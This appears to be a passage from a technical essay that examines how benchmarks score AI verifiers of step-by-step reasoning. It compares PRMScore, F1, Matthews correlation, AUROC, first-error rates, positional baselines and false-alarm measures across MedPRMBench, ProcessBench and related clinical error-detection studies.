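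This is a calculation, not a measurement, and the two rates could easily change in chains with fewer errors or with errors that models made on their own. They might even improve, because the PRM flags a step in only 2.0% of clean chains, far fewer than its false-alarm rate of 4.8% per correct step in corrupted chains would suggest. The calculation does show that a change in the mix of steps can cause a large drop even if the verifier is no worse.

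The next table does the same for other verifiers. The PRMs are two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the same data. In the 37% column, the scores for the PRMs, GPT-5.4 and the critic that flags nothing are published. All other scores are calculated.

| Verifier | Error recall | Correct-step acceptance | PRMScore, 37% wrong | PRMScore, 16% wrong | PRMScore, 5% wrong |
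|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM from Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 95.2 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 76.8 |
| PRM from Qwen3-4B | 83.0 | 89.8 | 86.4 | 81.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.4 as critic | 79.0 | 74.3 | 75.4 | 66.8 | 54.2 |
| Coin toss | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.2 | 43.5 | 37.3 |
| Flags nothing | 0.0 | 100.0 | 38.5 | 45.7 | 48.7 |
| Flags everything | 100.0 | 0.0 | 27.2 | 13.8 | 4.8 |

The two PRMs are nearly tied on MedPRMBench, where 37% of steps are wrong. The smaller one catches more errors but raises about twice as many false alarms, and at that error rate these differences cancel out. When only 5% of steps are wrong, the larger model leads by almost eight points because false alarms dominate, and GPT-5.4 scores only 5.5 points above a critic that never flags anything. The choice between the two PRMs therefore matters for verifying mostly sound reasoning, even though their published scores are nearly equal.

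The table includes a 16% column because roughly that share of steps is wrong in *PRMBench*, where an average chain has 2.1 wrong steps out of 13.4. A PRMScore of 65 therefore reflects a different verifier quality on that benchmark than on MedPRMBench, even apart from the difference between mathematics and medicine. With the same error recall and acceptance, GPT-5.4 would have a PRMScore of 75.4 on one mix of correct and wrong steps and 66.8 on the other.

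The share of wrong steps also affects the random baseline. A coin toss would score 50 only if half the steps were wrong, and at 16% it scores about 43.5. *PRMBench* puts random guessing at 50.0 and describes some models as worse than random. Math-Shepherd-7B, an early mathematics PRM, scored 47.0, which is somewhat better than a coin toss at 16%.

Error recall and correct-step acceptance are both worth publishing because they don't depend on p. Readers can use them to recompute PRMScore for whatever share of wrong steps they expect, as the table does.

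For verifiers that return probabilities, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is another measure that doesn't depend on p. It also doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a step. AUROC is the probability that the verifier gives a randomly chosen correct step a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong step, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The trained PRM reaches 0.952 on MedPRMBench's corrupted chains.

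One of the paper's side experiments shows why AUROC can be useful. Zheng and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen3-8B on *PRMBench* with two different prompts. Its PRMScore was 23.4 with one prompt and 29.6 with the other, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.659 to 0.647. The change of prompt made the model flag fewer steps without making it better at telling right steps from wrong ones. But a user has to set a threshold to get a verdict on each step, and AUROC doesn't measure how well that threshold works. It also can't be computed for a critic that returns only plus and minus signs.

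### Clean chains don't count

PRMScore uses only the steps in MedPRMBench's corrupted chains, about half of the total, so a false alarm on a clean chain doesn't lower the score.

Leaving out clean chains can change which critic ranks higher, as the invented example shows. Suppose critics A and C also read a clean chain of ten steps on the same case. A accepts all ten steps and C flags two of them. Under the benchmark's rules, their PRMScores stay at 0.867 and 0.890, with C ahead. If the clean chain counted, C would have three caught errors, no missed errors, three false alarms and 14 correctly accepted steps, for a PRMScore of 0.785. A would have two caught errors, one missed error, no false alarms and 17 correctly accepted steps, for a PRMScore of 0.886, which would put A ahead.

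PRMScore is poorly suited to clean chains alone because they contain no wrong steps, so error-class F1 can't rise above zero and even a perfect verifier would score at most 50. *PRMBench* faced this problem in its category for multiple solutions, which consists entirely of correct chains. Several models score 100.0 there, which is possible only if the score for that category leaves out error-class F1. Any model that never flags a step as wrong would therefore get a perfect score in this category. One of the models that scored 100.0, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, catches only 15.9% of wrong steps across the whole benchmark.

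Pooling clean and corrupted chains would avoid the problem and lower the share of wrong steps in MedPRMBench to about 19%. Zheng and colleagues instead report the share of clean chains with at least one false alarm as a separate figure. This is arguably more informative, but only for readers who look beyond the headline score.

### Other ways to combine the counts

*MR-GSM8K*, the benchmark of worked solutions to grade-school problems, has a composite called MR-Score. The first of its three parts measures how well a model separates correct solutions from flawed ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). In the notation from earlier, but with c, m, f and a now counting whole solutions instead of steps:

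MCC = (c × a − f × m) / √((c + f)(c + m)(a + f)(a + m))

The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is right, about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the labels, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. MR-Score counts negative values as 0.

The designers chose the coefficient because many of the models they tested called nearly everything correct or nearly everything wrong, and they wanted such models to score close to zero. WizardMath-v1.1-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, accepted 99.3% of the correct solutions and rejected only 0.5% of the flawed ones, so its coefficient is 0. Its F1, with correct solutions as the positive class, would have been about 64%, because nearly half of the solutions are correct and it accepted almost all of them. PRMScore has a milder version of this weakness, since a critic that flags nothing still gets 38.5 on MedPRMBench. On MedPRMBench's step verdicts,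 QwQ-32B's coefficient works out to about 0.02, which describes that critic more fairly than its PRMScore of 39.0.

The other two parts of MR-Score have the number of flawed solutions as their denominator:

step accuracy = flawed solutions whose first error the model locates / all flawed solutions

reason accuracy = flawed solutions whose first error the model locates and correctly explains / all flawed solutions

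MR-Score is a weighted sum of the three parts. The paper doesn't list the weights, but 0.2 for the coefficient, 0.3 for step accuracy and 0.5 for reason accuracy reproduce its results. For example, GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.3, 48.8 and 46.3 on these, which gives the published score of 50.5.

Half of the score thus depends on explaining the error. This makes it hard to do well by luck, but scoring takes more work because a person or another model has to grade every explanation. The weights are harder to defend. The designers set them by trial and error to spread the models' scores far apart, taking the difficulty of each task into account. This makes the models easier to rank, but the weights don't reflect how much each skill matters to someone who uses the critic.

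The Matthews coefficient also cannot show how often a critic errs in each direction, because no single number can. With no examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V2, a large open model, accepted 60.1% of correct solutions and rejected 87.2% of flawed ones. With three examples, two of them correct solutions, it accepted 88.2% of correct solutions and rejected 61.5% of flawed ones. The model had become more lenient, but its coefficient hardly changed, rising from 49.4 to 51.2 on a scale of 100.

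A simpler choice is to report error-class F1 alone. In *CRITICBENCH*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) asked 17 models to judge whole responses to mathematics, coding, common-sense and other reasoning tasks. They scored the models by F1, with wrong responses as the class to find, rather than by accuracy, because the numbers of right and wrong responses can be unequal and models have their own biases.

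In Lin and colleagues' data, 51.63% of the responses are wrong, and they give random guessing an F1 score of 50.80, which is what the formula yields for a coin toss. This baseline is too easy to beat, because a critic that called every response wrong would have a precision of 0.516 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 68.1. When the prompt included worked examples, only GPT-4 scored higher than that, at 86.0. The next best model, Mixtral-8×7B, scored 64.0. Because models with more than 13 billion parameters beat random guessing, Lin and colleagues conclude that these models have some ability to critique. They may well be right, but the F1 scores can't establish it, since a model can pass 50.8 by flagging more than half of the responses at random.

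Flagging too few responses also lowers F1. Vicuna-13B, an older open chat model, flagged 22% of the responses when the prompt asked only for a verdict, but 4.8% when it asked for an analysis first, and its F1 fell from 41.0 to 11.8. These figures imply that roughly 70% of its flags were right under either prompt, so F1 fell because the model flagged fewer responses, not because its flags became less accurate.

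PRMScore is a clear improvement on error-class F1 alone because it includes a second F1. A critic that flags every step scores 27.2 on MedPRMBench with PRMScore, instead of 54.4 with error-class F1. PRMScore is a reasonable default among the composite scores in use, provided that it is reported with the two rates behind it and the share of wrong steps.

### One name, several quantities

MedPRMBench uses "Acc" for two different measures. In its main results table, "Acc" is error recall, and a reader who took it for ordinary accuracy would think that QwQ-32B was the best critic in the table. In the detailed tables for each error type, "Acc" is ordinary accuracy, and error recall is labelled "Negative Acc".

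"Negative F1" has opposite meanings in two of the papers. It is the F1 for finding wrong steps in *PRMBench*, but the F1 for finding correct steps in the detailed tables of Zheng and colleagues, where the plain "F1" column is for wrong steps. The "negative F1" scores in *PRMBench* therefore correspond to the plain "F1" scores in those tables, and the two "negative F1" columns shouldn't be compared.

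ProcessBench, the mathematics benchmark that tests only for the first error, also reports an "F1", but calculates it over whole solutions instead of individual steps. The PRM trained on MedPRMBench has an F1 of 55.3 on ProcessBench, which can't be compared with its error-class F1 of 82.5 on the medical chains.

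## Scoring the first error

PRMScore gives equal weight to every wrong step, but a reviewer of a flawed chain needs to know where to start. In the teratoma chain, the invented AFP result appears at step 5, and steps 8 and 9 rely on it. A doctor who starts at step 8 may accept that step because it is a reasonable inference from a lab value, while one who starts at step 5 can look for the value in the case and find that it isn't there.

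Scoring only the first error also means the designers don't have to label the steps that build on it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that finds x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then applies algebra correctly to the wrong number.

A first-error score leaves out most mistakes. In MedPRMBench's test set, 6,500 of about 22,100 wrong steps are first errors, so about 70% go unscored. Fixing the first error can leave later ones in place, because the pipeline preferentially combines error types that change different steps.

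### Lenient, strict and ProcessBench's F1

The lenient rate is the share of corrupted chains in which the verifier flags the first wrong step, whatever else it flags. The strict rate also requires that it flag no earlier step.

ProcessBench has the verifier return a single answer, which is either the number of the first wrong step or "none". Let E be the share of flawed solutions for which it names the right step, and C the share of correct solutions for which it answers "none". The score is their harmonic mean:

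ProcessBench F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

E is the same as the strict rate. Each share comes from its own group of solutions, so the score, unlike PRMScore, doesn't depend on the proportion of flawed solutions. The benchmark computes F1 separately for four sets of problems and averages the results.

A verifier that does well on only correct or only flawed solutions therefore scores poorly. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new mathematics PRM, lists results for Qwen2.5-Math-72B on Olympiad problems. The model answered "none" for 97.3% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 19.5% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 32.5.

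The four critics from the ten-step example, where steps 4, 7 and 8 are wrong, show how the measures differ. On the clean chain for the same case, A and D flag nothing, B flags every step and C flags two.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps flagged in the corrupted chain | 4, 7 | all | 2, 4, 7, 8 | none |
| Lenient: first error flagged | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Strict: first error is the earliest flag | yes | no | no | no |
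| "None" on the clean chain | yes | no | no | yes |
| ProcessBench F1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PRMScore, corrupted chain only | 0.867 | 0.231 | 0.890 | 0.412 |

C had the higher PRMScore, but A leads on the strict rate and on ProcessBench's F1. A's missed bleeding check at step 8 no longer lowers its score, because it comes after the first error. C fails the whole corrupted chain because its one false alarm there falls on step 2, before the first error. The same false alarm on step 5 would not have counted, because the first error comes earlier.

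Whether that is fair depends on how the flags are used. A doctor who follows C's flags checks step 2, finds nothing wrong and moves on to step 4. The strict rate is better suited to a program that cuts the chain at the first flag and has a model rewrite the rest, because C's flag on step 2 would make the program throw away two sound steps.

The lenient rate has a worse flaw, which B exposes. B flags every step and gets full marks. More generally, a critic that flags each step at random with probability r has a lenient rate of r, so it can reach 100% by flagging more. Its strict rate on a chain whose first error is at step k is

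r × (1 − r)^(k − 1)

because it must leave the k − 1 earlier steps alone. For k = 3, this is never more than 15%, however often the critic flags.

The "First" column in MedPRMBench's main results table reports the lenient rate. QwQ-32B has the highest score of the 20 critics, 89.9%, but accepts only 15.9% of correct steps. If it judged steps independently, it would leave two correct opening steps unflagged about 2.5% of the time, so its strict rate on chains with a first error at step 3 would be around 2%. The real figure may be higher, since false alarms could cluster in certain chains. The strict rate would also be higher on chains that go wrong at step 1, because they have no earlier steps to flag.

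The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained has a lenient rate of 92.3% and a strict rate of 89.0%. Of 6,500 corrupted chains, it missed the first error in about 500 and flagged it after an earlier false alarm in about 215. The paper's abstract gives the strict rate. QwQ-32B has almost the same figure in the "First" column, but that figure is not a strict rate. Zheng and colleagues publish strict rates only for the PRMs they trained, so these PRMs can't be compared fairly with the prompted critics on this measure.

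The paper contains everything needed to apply ProcessBench's formula to those PRMs on medical chains. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| PRM trained from | PRMScore | Strict rate | Clean chains with no flag | F1 by ProcessBench's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6 | 89.0 | 98.0 | 93.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2 | 88.7 | 97.5 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 87.4 | 94.0 | 90.6 |

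The model with the highest PRMScore isn't the best at finding where a chain goes wrong, though the top two are very close. The formula also allows a rough comparison across subjects. The PRM trained from Qwen3-8B scores 93.3 on planted medical errors of the kind it was trained on, and 55.3 on ProcessBench, which uses mathematical errors that models made on their own.

First-error scores can also hide improvements. Physician review of the training labels raised the PRM's error recall by more than six points but barely changed the strict rate, which was 88.3% with review and 88.5% without it.

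### First errors found, later errors missed

Gemini 3.1 Pro flags 67.8% of first errors but only 41.5% of all wrong steps. Subtracting the first errors from the totals gives an estimate of how often it flags later ones.

| Verifier | First errors flagged (%) | All wrong steps flagged (%) | Later wrong steps flagged (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained PRM (Qwen3-8B) | 92.3 | 75.7 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B | 89.9 | 85.7 | 84 |
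| GPT-5.4 | 83.0 | 79.0 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8 | 41.5 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 14.2 | 39.4 | 50 |

Gemini's drop from 68% to 31% is far larger than GPT-5.4's. One possible reason is that Gemini does not flag later steps that only inherit an earlier error. The prompt tells critics to evaluate each step independently. A model could take this to mean that it should accept the earlier steps and check only the new inference, so it would pass a sound deduction from an invented lab value.

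This is conjecture, and one result counts against it as a full explanation. In chains with unnecessary steps, such as a needless brain scan followed by a needless recording of brain activity, the second mistake doesn't depend on the first. Yet Gemini flags 57.5% of first errors in these chains and, by the same kind of calculation, about 18% of later ones. Many of these chains also contain other types of error, which weakens this evidence. Gemini may also flag only the more blatant errors, and the most blatant may tend to come first. Asking it to explain why it accepted the later steps would help distinguish these explanations.

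Mathematics PRMs show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs judging each step without a record of their earlier verdicts identified the first error but then failed to keep track of it in 45.1% of cases. Giving them that record reduced the figure to 35.5%.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, has the opposite problem. In chains that contain a false medical fact, it flags first errors less often (14.5%) than correct steps (20.7%), perhaps because it rarely flags anything near the start of a chain. Its error recall of 39.4% does not reflect this problem. A reviewer who relied on the model to decide where to start would usually start too late.

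### What to do with the steps that follow

Researchers disagree about how to label the steps after a first error. The simplest rule labels them all wrong. This has some appeal in medicine, since nobody should act on a conclusion that depends on an invented test result, however sound the inference. But not every later step depends on the error. In the chain about the man on clozapine, step 1 wrongly dismisses a serious allergic emergency, and step 2 rules out heat urticaria, a rash on heated skin, for unrelated reasons. On MedPRMBench, where chains average 9.6 steps, the rule would raise the average number of steps labelled wrong from 3.3 to 7.4 per chain.

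MedPRMBench judges each step separately by design, but its labels treat inherited errors inconsistently, as in the farmer's chain. The pipeline may be the cause. The instructions for one error type include a worked example in which a patient has dangerously high potassium, but the corrupted reasoning calls the patient's electrolytes normal and then leaves out the treatment. The example labels only the false claim as the root error and describes the later steps as propagating it. However, the program that compares the two chains marks all the changed steps as wrong, which leaves physicians to decide case by case.

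A third approach allows for later steps that correct the first error. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) object to methods that assume every step after the first error is wrong, because models that reason at length often notice and correct their mistakes. Their labels distinguish error propagation, where later steps build on the mistake, from error cessation, where the reasoning corrects it. They used a language model to label 1.7 million samples this way and trained a PRM on them. It outperformed existing open PRMs at judging steps and at guiding a search for solutions.

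One step in a clinical chain might assume normal kidney function, and a later step might note that the case gives no creatinine result and request one before any contrast dye. Under the first rule, the request would count as wrong. Under Yang and colleagues' approach, the error ends with the request, which surely describes the reasoning better. A reviewer using the first-error rate would still be sent to the original assumption, even though the chain has already corrected it.

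Self-correction also makes the first error harder to find for a PRM that sees only the question and the steps so far. Zhang and colleagues found that without later steps, PRMs located the first error in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. When the PRMs could also read the later steps, they named the wrong step in 15.7% of cases. Much of the improvement came in cases where a detour looked like a mistake until later steps used it.

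None of MedPRMBench's 14 error types is a mistake that the chain later repairs, so the third approach would change few of its labels. That approach matters more for reasoning that models write on their own. A second label could settle much of the dispute by recording whether a step is wrong in itself or only because it relies on an earlier wrong step. Researchers could then compute scores with or without counting the dependent steps as errors, though physicians would have more to review.

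Even the position of the first error can be uncertain. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them reference solutions. For the hardest set of problems, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the correct solutions that the benchmark kept, but on only 47.8% of the flawed ones. When the first three disagreed, the team added up to two more annotators and discarded the solution if no three agreed. This removed about 30% of all solutions.

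### Rules that read nothing

A first-error score can also be high because errors tend to occur in the same place. A positional baseline measures this effect by always predicting the same step, such as the last, without reading the chain. A verifier shows skill only to the extent that it beats the best positional baseline.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, applied this test to AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one of their test beds, agents handle simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and a monitor has to name the decisive step in each failed run. Always naming the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs. This beat every other method they tried there, including a GPT-4o judge that read the full transcripts.

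The labeling convention explains most of this. Agents usually failed by giving up, so no single action had made the goal unreachable. By convention, the step where the agent gave up was labeled as the decisive one. In a larger set of 596 failures, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1%. When Naagarajan and Streif counted only failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule performed near chance. On one airline set, telling another judge about the convention raised its accuracy from 41% to 85%, because it had mostly been using a different definition of the decisive step.

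The problem is much smaller in ProcessBench. On mathematics benchmarks of this kind, the best simple positional rule does about 1.1 times as well as random guessing, compared with 1.9 to 3.3 times on agent benchmarks. Errors in ProcessBench cluster in the early steps, so a rule that always names the most common position does somewhat better. However, any rule that always names a step scores zero on the benchmark's F1, because it never answers "none" and so gets every correct solution wrong.

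MedPRMBench's first errors also come early, at step 3.2 of 9.6 on average, and Zheng and colleagues report no positional baseline. In one side experiment, they compare the wording of correct and wrong steps from the same position. This removes position as a clue, so it doesn't measure how much position helps.

A baseline would be cheap to compute, because it needs only the length of each chain and the position of its first error, both of which are in the public test set. Naagarajan and Streif score rules that name the first, middle or last step, along with random guessing. They choose the best positional rule on a random half of the data and test it on the other half, so that the choice doesn't flatter the rule. The result to report is then the lift:

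lift = verifier's accuracy − accuracy of the best positional rule

For MedPRMBench, the candidates should include "always step 2" and "always step 3", and perhaps a rule that depends on the chain's length. A fair comparison would also need strict rates for all 20 critics, which Zheng and colleagues could calculate from the verdicts they already have.

The published average doesn't show how the positions of first errors are spread, so we can't use it to work out how well always choosing step 3 would do. The paper's printed examples include first errors at every step from 1 to 5, so always choosing the same step is unlikely to come near the trained PRM's 89.0%.

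First errors come 2.2 steps after step 1 on average. If more than 44% of them came at step 6 or later, at least five steps after step 1, the average would be higher, so at least 56% must fall within the first five steps. A rule that flags the first five steps of every chain without reading them would therefore have a lenient rate of about 56% or more. This floor is approximate for the test set because the average also includes the training questions. Seven of the 20 prompted critics score below 56%, including four of the five medical models, all four with rates under 30%.

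## False alarms and how they are measured

The easiest way for a critic model to catch more errors is to flag more steps, but this also causes more false alarms. A doctor who gets too many wastes time checking sound reasoning and may start to ignore the flags.

MedPRMBench measures false alarms in two ways. One is the share of correct steps that a verifier flags in corrupted chains, which is 100% minus correct-step acceptance. The other is the clean-chain false-alarm rate, the share of clean chains in which the verifier flags at least one step. The second rate is closer to what a user would notice, since one flag is enough to send a sound chain back for review.

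### Where the false alarms fall

The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained from Qwen3-8B flags 4.8% of the correct steps in corrupted chains. Clean chains have 8.4 steps on average. If the PRM flagged their steps at the same rate, and each flag were independent of the others, the share of clean chains with an alarm would be

1 − 0.952^8.4 ≈ 0.34

The observed share is 2.0%, or about 130 of 6,500 chains. The other two PRMs show the same pattern.

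| PRM trained from | Correct steps flagged in corrupted chains (%) | Clean chains with an alarm (%, calculated) | Clean chains with an alarm (%, observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.8 | 34 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 49 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.2 | 60 | 6.0 |

Correct steps must be more likely to be flagged when their chain contains an error, because bunching can't explain the whole difference. Even if the first PRM had flagged every step in those 130 clean chains, it would have flagged only about 2% of all clean steps, assuming the chains were of ordinary length.

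The PRM raises about 1,780 false alarms in corrupted chains, and most seem to come after the first error. In about 215 of these chains, it flags a correct step before flagging the first error. If those chains contain nearly all the early false alarms, with one each, the PRM wrongly flags about 1.5% of correct steps before the first error and about 7% of those after it.

One likely reason is that the labels sometimes treat a step as correct even though it relies on an earlier error, as in the farmer's chain. In the chain with the invented consensus statement, step 4 gives a tumour lower priority because of a made-up figure in step 2, yet flagging step 4 counts as a false alarm.

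Results for the prompted critics fit this explanation. The nine large models accessed over the internet accept an average of 73.5% of correct steps in chains with a redundant step, and 67.7% in chains with an overconfident claim that contradicts the case. All nine accept a smaller share in the second group. A false claim about the patient undermines any later step that relies on it, whereas a needless scan leaves the later reasoning intact. The comparison is rough because many chains contain several kinds of error. The trained PRM accepts about 95% in both groups, perhaps because it has learned patterns in the benchmark's labels.

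Some of the early false alarms are also questionable. The PRM scores each step using only the question and the chain up to that point, so if a corrupted chain opens with the same steps as its clean counterpart, those steps must get the same scores in both. But only about 130 clean chains have any alarm, while 215 corrupted chains have an early one. So in at least 75 of those 215, the text before the first labelled error must differ from the clean version.

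One likely cause is that the pipeline applied physicians' corrections only to the clean chains, so some of these "false alarms" may be real mistakes that a physician had already found. Zheng and colleagues could check this by comparing each falsely flagged step with its clean counterpart.

The PRM's false-alarm rate on clean chains is low, but it could be much higher on reasoning from other sources. The PRM trained on 6,870 clean chains from the same pipeline as the test chains, which gave it many examples of that pipeline's sound reasoning, including filler such as "Standard processing applied."

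The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Training without physician review raised the clean-chain rate but lowered the share of correct steps flagged in corrupted chains, from 5.7% to 3.7%.

Zheng and colleagues do not report how often any prompted critic raises a false alarm on clean chains. Their main table and a later rerun of six open critics cover only corrupted chains. GPT-5.4 flags 25.7% of the correct steps in corrupted chains. If false alarms on different steps were independent, that rate would produce an alarm in about 92% of clean chains. This estimate is unreliable, because the same calculation gave a rate 17 times too high for the trained PRM.

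The missing figures may already exist for some critics. The team tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 on 800 questions to check how much results vary between runs. The paper mentions 1,600 question-chain pairs, so the critics apparently read the clean chains as well, but it gives only PRMScores for this check.

### Operating points and thresholds

A verifier's operating point is the balance it strikes between catching wrong steps and accepting correct ones. Zheng and colleagues describe it by subtracting error recall from the correct-step acceptance rate. The difference is negative when the verifier leans towards flagging steps and positive when it leans towards accepting them.

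| Verifier | Error recall (%) | Correct-step acceptance (%) | Gap (points) | Flags that are right (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 85.7 | 15.9 | −69.8 | 38 |
| Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 (the PRM from Yun and colleagues) | 83.8 | 39.9 | −43.9 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5 | 69.1 | −13.4 | 61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 | −4.7 | 65 |
| Trained PRM (Qwen3-8B) | 75.7 | 95.2 | +19.5 | 90 |
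| Meditron3-8B | 9.7 | 96.4 | +86.7 | 62 |

A corrupted chain has 9.1 steps on average. QwQ-32B flags 7.7 of them, and 38% of its flags are right. Flagging steps at random would do almost as well, since 37% of the steps are wrong, so a user would learn almost nothing from QwQ's flags. About 62% of Meditron3-8B's flags are right, but it raises only about one for every two chains.

Guessing by coin toss gives a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't show that a critic is good. The gap is useful alongside the sum of the two accuracies. The trained PRM clearly has the highest sum in the table, even though its gap is larger than GPT-5.4's.

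If a user raised a PRM's threshold from the benchmark's 0.5 to 0.8, the PRM would also flag steps with probabilities between those values. Error recall would rise or stay the same, and acceptance would fall or stay the same. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots error recall against the share of correct steps flagged at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. For the trained PRM, AUROC rises from 0.952 on corrupted chains alone to 0.978 with clean chains included.

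Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 before testing, so they could not pick the value that made their PRM look best. But 0.5 has no clinical justification. A hospital that wanted to catch more missed safety checks might choose a higher threshold and accept having to review more flagged steps.

The same threshold also gives different results on other datasets. On ProcessBench, the trained PRM accepts 95.4% of correct steps, about the same share as on medical chains, but its error recall falls to 53.1%. On PRMBench, it accepts 97.8% of correct steps and catches only 24.7% of errors. A hospital would therefore need to measure both rates on its own cases.

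Adjusting thresholds can also make comparisons fairer. On PRMBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B caught 97.5% of errors, compared with 24.7% for the trained version, but it accepted only 10.0% of correct steps. Zheng and colleagues lowered its threshold until it accepted about as many correct steps as the trained version. They set the threshold on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating through all five parts. The untrained model then caught 7.6% of errors with one prompt and 8.5% with another. With about the same number of false alarms, the trained version therefore caught roughly three times as many errors.

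A critic that returns only plus and minus signs has no threshold to adjust, but the four critics in the 800-question check gave each step a validity score, so a user could set a threshold on that score. The other option is to change the prompt, which can have unpredictable effects.

### Pairs of notes that differ by one sentence

Benchmarks with matched pairs allow a stricter test. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, used a correct and an incorrect version of each clinical note, which differ by one sentence. The model reads each version separately and decides whether it contains an error.

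They tested 15 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, including five specialised for medicine. The four test sets contain 286 English pairs from MEDEC, 104 English and 100 Chinese pairs from MedErrBench, and 190 Japanese pairs from a benchmark called MedRECT. They ran each model on every test set with a neutral prompt and with a conservative one that instructed it to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. They ran each prompt once with random sampling and once without, for 240 runs in all.

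For each pair of notes, the model can flag only the note with the error, only the correct note, both, or neither. The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in which it flags only the note with the error.

This rate has a simple upper bound. Sensitivity is the share of notes with an error that the model flags, and specificity is the share of correct notes that it clears. Among N pairs, every both-correct pair includes a flagged note with an error, so there can't be more both-correct pairs than such notes. Dividing both numbers by N shows that the both-correct rate is at most the sensitivity. Every both-correct pair also includes a cleared correct note, so the rate is at most the specificity too. Therefore

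both-correct rate ≤ min(sensitivity, specificity)

The both-correct rate also has a lower bound of sensitivity + specificity − 1. The model fails on the erroneous note in a share 1 − sensitivity of the pairs and on the correct note in a share 1 − specificity, and the both-correct rate is lowest when these failures never fall in the same pair. A model with 90% on both measures must get both notes right in at least 80% of pairs, so bias can distort its score only slightly.

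F1 penalizes false alarms much less than specificity or the both-correct rate does, as the CRITICBENCH results showed. On balanced pairs, a model that always answers "error" has an F1 of 2/3, but its specificity and both-correct rate are both 0.

Several real models came close to this. On MEDEC, the three models with the highest F1 scores, all above 0.65, had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. On three of the four test sets, none of the top three models by F1 was among the top three by both-correct rate. Someone who chose a model by F1 would often have picked one that flags nearly everything.

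Thirteen of the 15 models had an average both-correct rate below the 25% expected from a coin toss for each note. On the Japanese set, where errors outnumber correct notes, guessing in proportion to the share of each gives about 22.9%. The table shows six of the models. Its last column follows from the four outcomes, because the both-correct rate minus the reversed rate equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. The reversed rates are approximate because the published sensitivity and specificity include some unpaired notes.

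| Model | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Both correct (%) | Reversed (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4 | 51.4 | 28.0 | 7 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0 | 73.5 | 25.7 | 5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2 | 56.0 | 23.1 | 6 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 7 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 3 |

A model that scores below 25% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Coin flips would give the two nearly identical notes different answers half the time, while a model that never noticed the changed sentence would usually give both the same answer and score close to 0.

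When Qwen 3-32B gives the two notes in a pair different verdicts, those verdicts are correct about four times in five, so it does detect some errors. Its main problem is that it gives both notes the same verdict in about 65% of pairs. When Mistral 7B's verdicts differ, they are no better than chance.

Medical training often improved the both-correct rate. Medical models scored higher than their general-purpose counterparts in four of five comparisons, and MedGemma 27B's rate was more than double that of Gemma 3-27B.

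The models' operating points, meaning how readily they flagged notes as containing errors, shifted between test sets and prompts. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. On at least one test set, seven models leaned towards flagging notes under the neutral prompt and towards clearing them under the conservative one. Llama 3.1-70B's both-correct rate on the English MedErrBench pairs ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% across the four runs. A hospital that tested this model with one prompt could badly misjudge how it would behave with another.

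Each model also had to quote the text it flagged as wrong. Zhang and Beheshti looked at the pairs in which a model flagged both notes. On MEDEC, the quotation from the note with the error matched the erroneous sentence in 69% of these pairs, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. In 38% of the pairs, the model quoted the relevant sentence in both notes, so it found the right place but also flagged the correct version.

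Zhang and Beheshti conclude that models are better at locating errors than at judging them, but acknowledge that the prominence of the changed sentence may explain part of the result. That sentence often states the diagnosis or treatment, which is an obvious thing to quote from any note, so a model could quote it every time without detecting an error. Asking models to quote the most important sentence, with no mention of errors, would show how much of the result prominence explains.

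The study's main limitation is its choice of models. Zhang and Beheshti tested only one proprietary model, GPT-5 mini, and only on MEDEC, where its both-correct rate was 42.3%, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. GPT-5 mini is a small model from August 2025, and current frontier models may do far better. All the models were tested without worked examples or task-specific training.

The errors are all substitutions within a single sentence, so the results don't cover omissions. The verdict also applies to the whole note, whereas a critic on MedPRMBench judges each step and can be right about some steps and wrong about others.

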